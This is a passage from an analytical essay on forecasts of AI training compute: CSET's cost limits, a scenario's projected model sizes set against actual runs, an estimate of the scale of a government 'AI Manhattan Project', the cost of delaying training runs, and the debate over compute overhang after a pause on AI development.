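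Prices made so little difference because, by the formula above, a price decline of 1.41x a year hardly slows the growth in cost when computation grows 11.5x a year. Even a budget ten times larger would have extended the trend by only about a year.

CSET also estimated the supply of chips, assuming that 35 million AI chips entered data centers each year and that each lasted three years. On the old trend, by December 2025 training a single model would need all of those chips for three years. Even if supply were ten times larger, the limit would come only a year later. Developers have good reason to keep runs much shorter than three years, and with an 8.6-month run the limit would come about seven months sooner.

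The trend broke, as CSET said it must. Its researchers suspected in 2022 that this had already happened, because GPT-3 and its successors had fallen below the line. At $105 million per 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4's run would have cost about $525 million, less than a fifty-thousandth of US output. CSET was less accurate in expecting future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on huge increases in computation, since training computation continued to grow about 5x a year. It made a good smaller estimate that a model 100 times as large as GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice Epoch's later estimate for GPT-4.

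*On AI and Compute* (2019) gave a similar warning before CSET did. It reports the researcher Ryan Carey's calculation that even companies like Google and Amazon could not sustain OpenAI's trend for more than about 2.5 years. The post also predicted a project of roughly 10^25 FLOP within five years, even if growth slowed. By one estimate, a human brain performs about that much computation in 18 years. GPT-4 passed that size in 2022. The post predicted that the right algorithms might still be missing when a project reached that size, so reaching a computational milestone does not establish when the associated capability will arrive.

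Dean's forecast starts from the supply of chips instead of their price. He expected chips to become 1.35x as efficient each year and chip production, limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, to grow 1.65x a year. Together, these would increase the world's AI computing power about 2.25x a year. The leading company's computing power would grow faster, at 3.4x a year, because its share of the total would rise. Dividing that 3.4x by the annual improvement in speed per dollar gives the growth in the company's spending, 2.4x a year.

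| Model in the scenario | Training period | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |

By late 2026 the known runs were well behind this schedule. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about half as much computation as Agent-0. If the reported duration of GPT-6 Astra's training run is correct, that run was the first known to reach about Agent-0's size, and it finished about a year later than Dean projected. Under the schedule, Agent-1 should have been at least four times the size of Agent-0 by February.

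Part of this gap arises because Dean counted seven or eight months of computing, including post-training, while the estimate for Astra covers one run of three or four months. Dean assigned about 40% of the leading company's computing power over that period to a single model. A company may also have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's AI computing capacity grew faster in 2026 than the 2.25x a year that Dean expected. He was right that packaging and memory would be the bottlenecks and that Rubin would enter mass production in late 2026. His projection seems to have gone wrong mainly because he overestimated how much of their hardware developers would devote to one model. They also needed hardware for experiments and customers, and their training runs were shorter than he assumed. Agent-2's training would last almost a year, longer than the 8.6-month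 limit.

The price forecast has been less accurate. Dean expected the cost of owning computing power equal to one H100 to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026, but rents for existing chips rose instead. A forecast based on supply can get the number of chips right and still be wrong about the price, which also depends on demand.

### Starting earlier with government money

A government could bring a large run forward by spending more than any company. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much sooner a run could happen if the US government pooled the country's AI hardware and spent as large a share of national output as it had on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of output at its peak, which would now be $122 billion a year. The Apollo program took 0.8%, or $244 billion.

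The calculation assumes three years of spending at the level of the Apollo program, with 80% going to hardware and speed per dollar improving 1.3x a year. A 100-day run at 40% of peak speed would then use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, or half that with 16-bit numbers.

Berg and Ho checked their first calculation by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers. Pooling that hardware would give the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimate that this would allow a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, although the assumptions of their first calculation would give 1.9 × 10^29. Their headline figure is a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

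Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* had found that companies could probably reach the same size by 2030 without such a project, so the government would gain about two years. The gain is small for such a large budget because companies were already increasing their training computation about 5x a year, and each further fivefold increase would put the government only one more year ahead. Berg and Ho expected that pooling existing hardware would by itself make the largest project four or five times as large, and they also estimated that this would gain about a year.

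A lack of power would probably not prevent the run. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. Berg and Ho worry more about the time needed for experiments. Developers usually test their methods in a series of increasingly large runs, and spending more can shorten that series only so much. Berg and Ho also warn that a purchase this large could raise prices and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

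Berg and Ho estimated what was feasible and did not predict that any government would do it. The government's lead over companies also depends on an early start. If the US government began the same three years of spending in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2029, hardly ahead of the companies. To do better, it would have to take over chips that companies already own. Company budgets have meanwhile reached the same order of magnitude as the government spending in the estimate. Nvidia's worldwide data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was almost half what Berg and Ho expected the United States to spend on hardware in an average year.

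### What a delay costs

Starting late costs less time than the delay itself, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. Suppose that a run would take L days if it started today, and that the developer starts d days late but still wants the same effective compute. With g as the daily growth rate of effective compute per dollar:

days late at the finish = d − L × (1 − e^(−gd))

If effective compute per dollar grows 4x a year, it rises about 5% in two weeks. A 90-day run delayed by two weeks then takes a little over 85 days and finishes about 9 days late. A developer that already owns its chips gains from waiting only if methods improve. The table shows the results for a 90-day run.

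| Delay to the start | Chips and methods improve, 4x a year | Only methods improve, 3x a year | Nothing improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9 days late | 10 days late | 14 days late |
| 90 days | 64 days late | 69 days late | 90 days late |
| 1 year | 298 days late | 305 days late | 1 year late |

The developer can never make up more time than the run was originally going to take. After a year's delay, even an instantaneous run would finish 275 days late. A longer planned run makes up more of a short delay, and at the optimal run length of 1/g, a small delay barely changes the finish date.

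It is optimistic to assume smooth improvement over two weeks, because a new chip will rarely come out in that time and a developer cannot rebuild its training methods around every new result. A developer that moves staff to safety work during a pause, as OpenAI did, may also improve its methods more slowly than usual. In practice, a 14-day delay would probably set a developer back by 10 to 14 days.

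### Compute overhang

After a long pause, a developer might prefer a much larger training run to a shorter one. One argument against pausing AI development relies on this possibility. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the ban, and once it ended, developers could use this compute overhang all at once. Capabilities might then jump toward their old trend, giving safety researchers and everyone else less time to adjust than steady progress would have.

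The size of the overhang depends on how far prices fall and how many chips accumulate during the ban. If computing power per dollar grew 1.35x a year, the same computing power would be about 4.5 times cheaper after five years. If the world's stock of AI chips also kept growing 2.6x a year, it would be 119 times as large. Without the ban, however, training runs growing 5x a year would have become about 3,100 times as large. A developer would therefore need 26 times its previous share of the world's chips to return to the old trend.

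AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress to see whether other technologies had caught up after a pause. It looked for cases where an outside cause had stopped progress while some important input kept improving, and where progress then sped up once the obstacle was gone.

The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and in the meantime engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars began to break records in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend before progress stalled again. Few people had put much money into these records, so nobody had tried very hard to use jet engines sooner.

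Other cases fit less well. Optical cables did return to their old trend after a pause, but the pause came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous changes to solve. After the United States repealed Prohibition, people drank less alcohol than they had before Prohibition began, which does not suggest that production had suddenly become cheaper.

AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely, and temporary bans often become permanent or leave stricter rules behind. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields and may not return. A ban can also reduce demand for the input. For example, a ban on AI progress would give companies less reason to make better AI chips.

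The argument that a ban on training would reduce demand for chips is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, because developers now need enormous numbers of chips to run finished models. If a ban covered only new training, companies could keep buying chips to serve existing customers, then use them for training as soon as the ban ended. This demand could also keep hardware improving, as demand from air forces and airlines did for jet engines.

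In a discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. Treaties limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during World War II. The study's author checked the example and found that the available tonnage figures were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The pattern was also clear only for the United States. Another commenter pointed out that the country built so many carriers because it was at war. The rise in spending explains the growth at least as well as the end of the treaties does.

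The same reader pointed out that overhang does not require catching up. Progress can be unusually fast in the year after a pause and still leave the technology behind where it would have been. This weakens the historical study as evidence against a jump, since its author looked mainly for returns to an earlier trend. But it also weakens the claim that pausing gains nothing, because the capabilities would still arrive later.

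Developers most clearly fail to catch up when something other than hardware was holding them back. A developer can start a run on a much larger cluster the day a ban ends, but it cannot immediately collect the data, rehire the researchers or repeat the smaller runs that would show whether its methods work at the new size. According to Berg and Ho, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected even without a ban, perhaps partly because such a large increase in scale requires trial runs.
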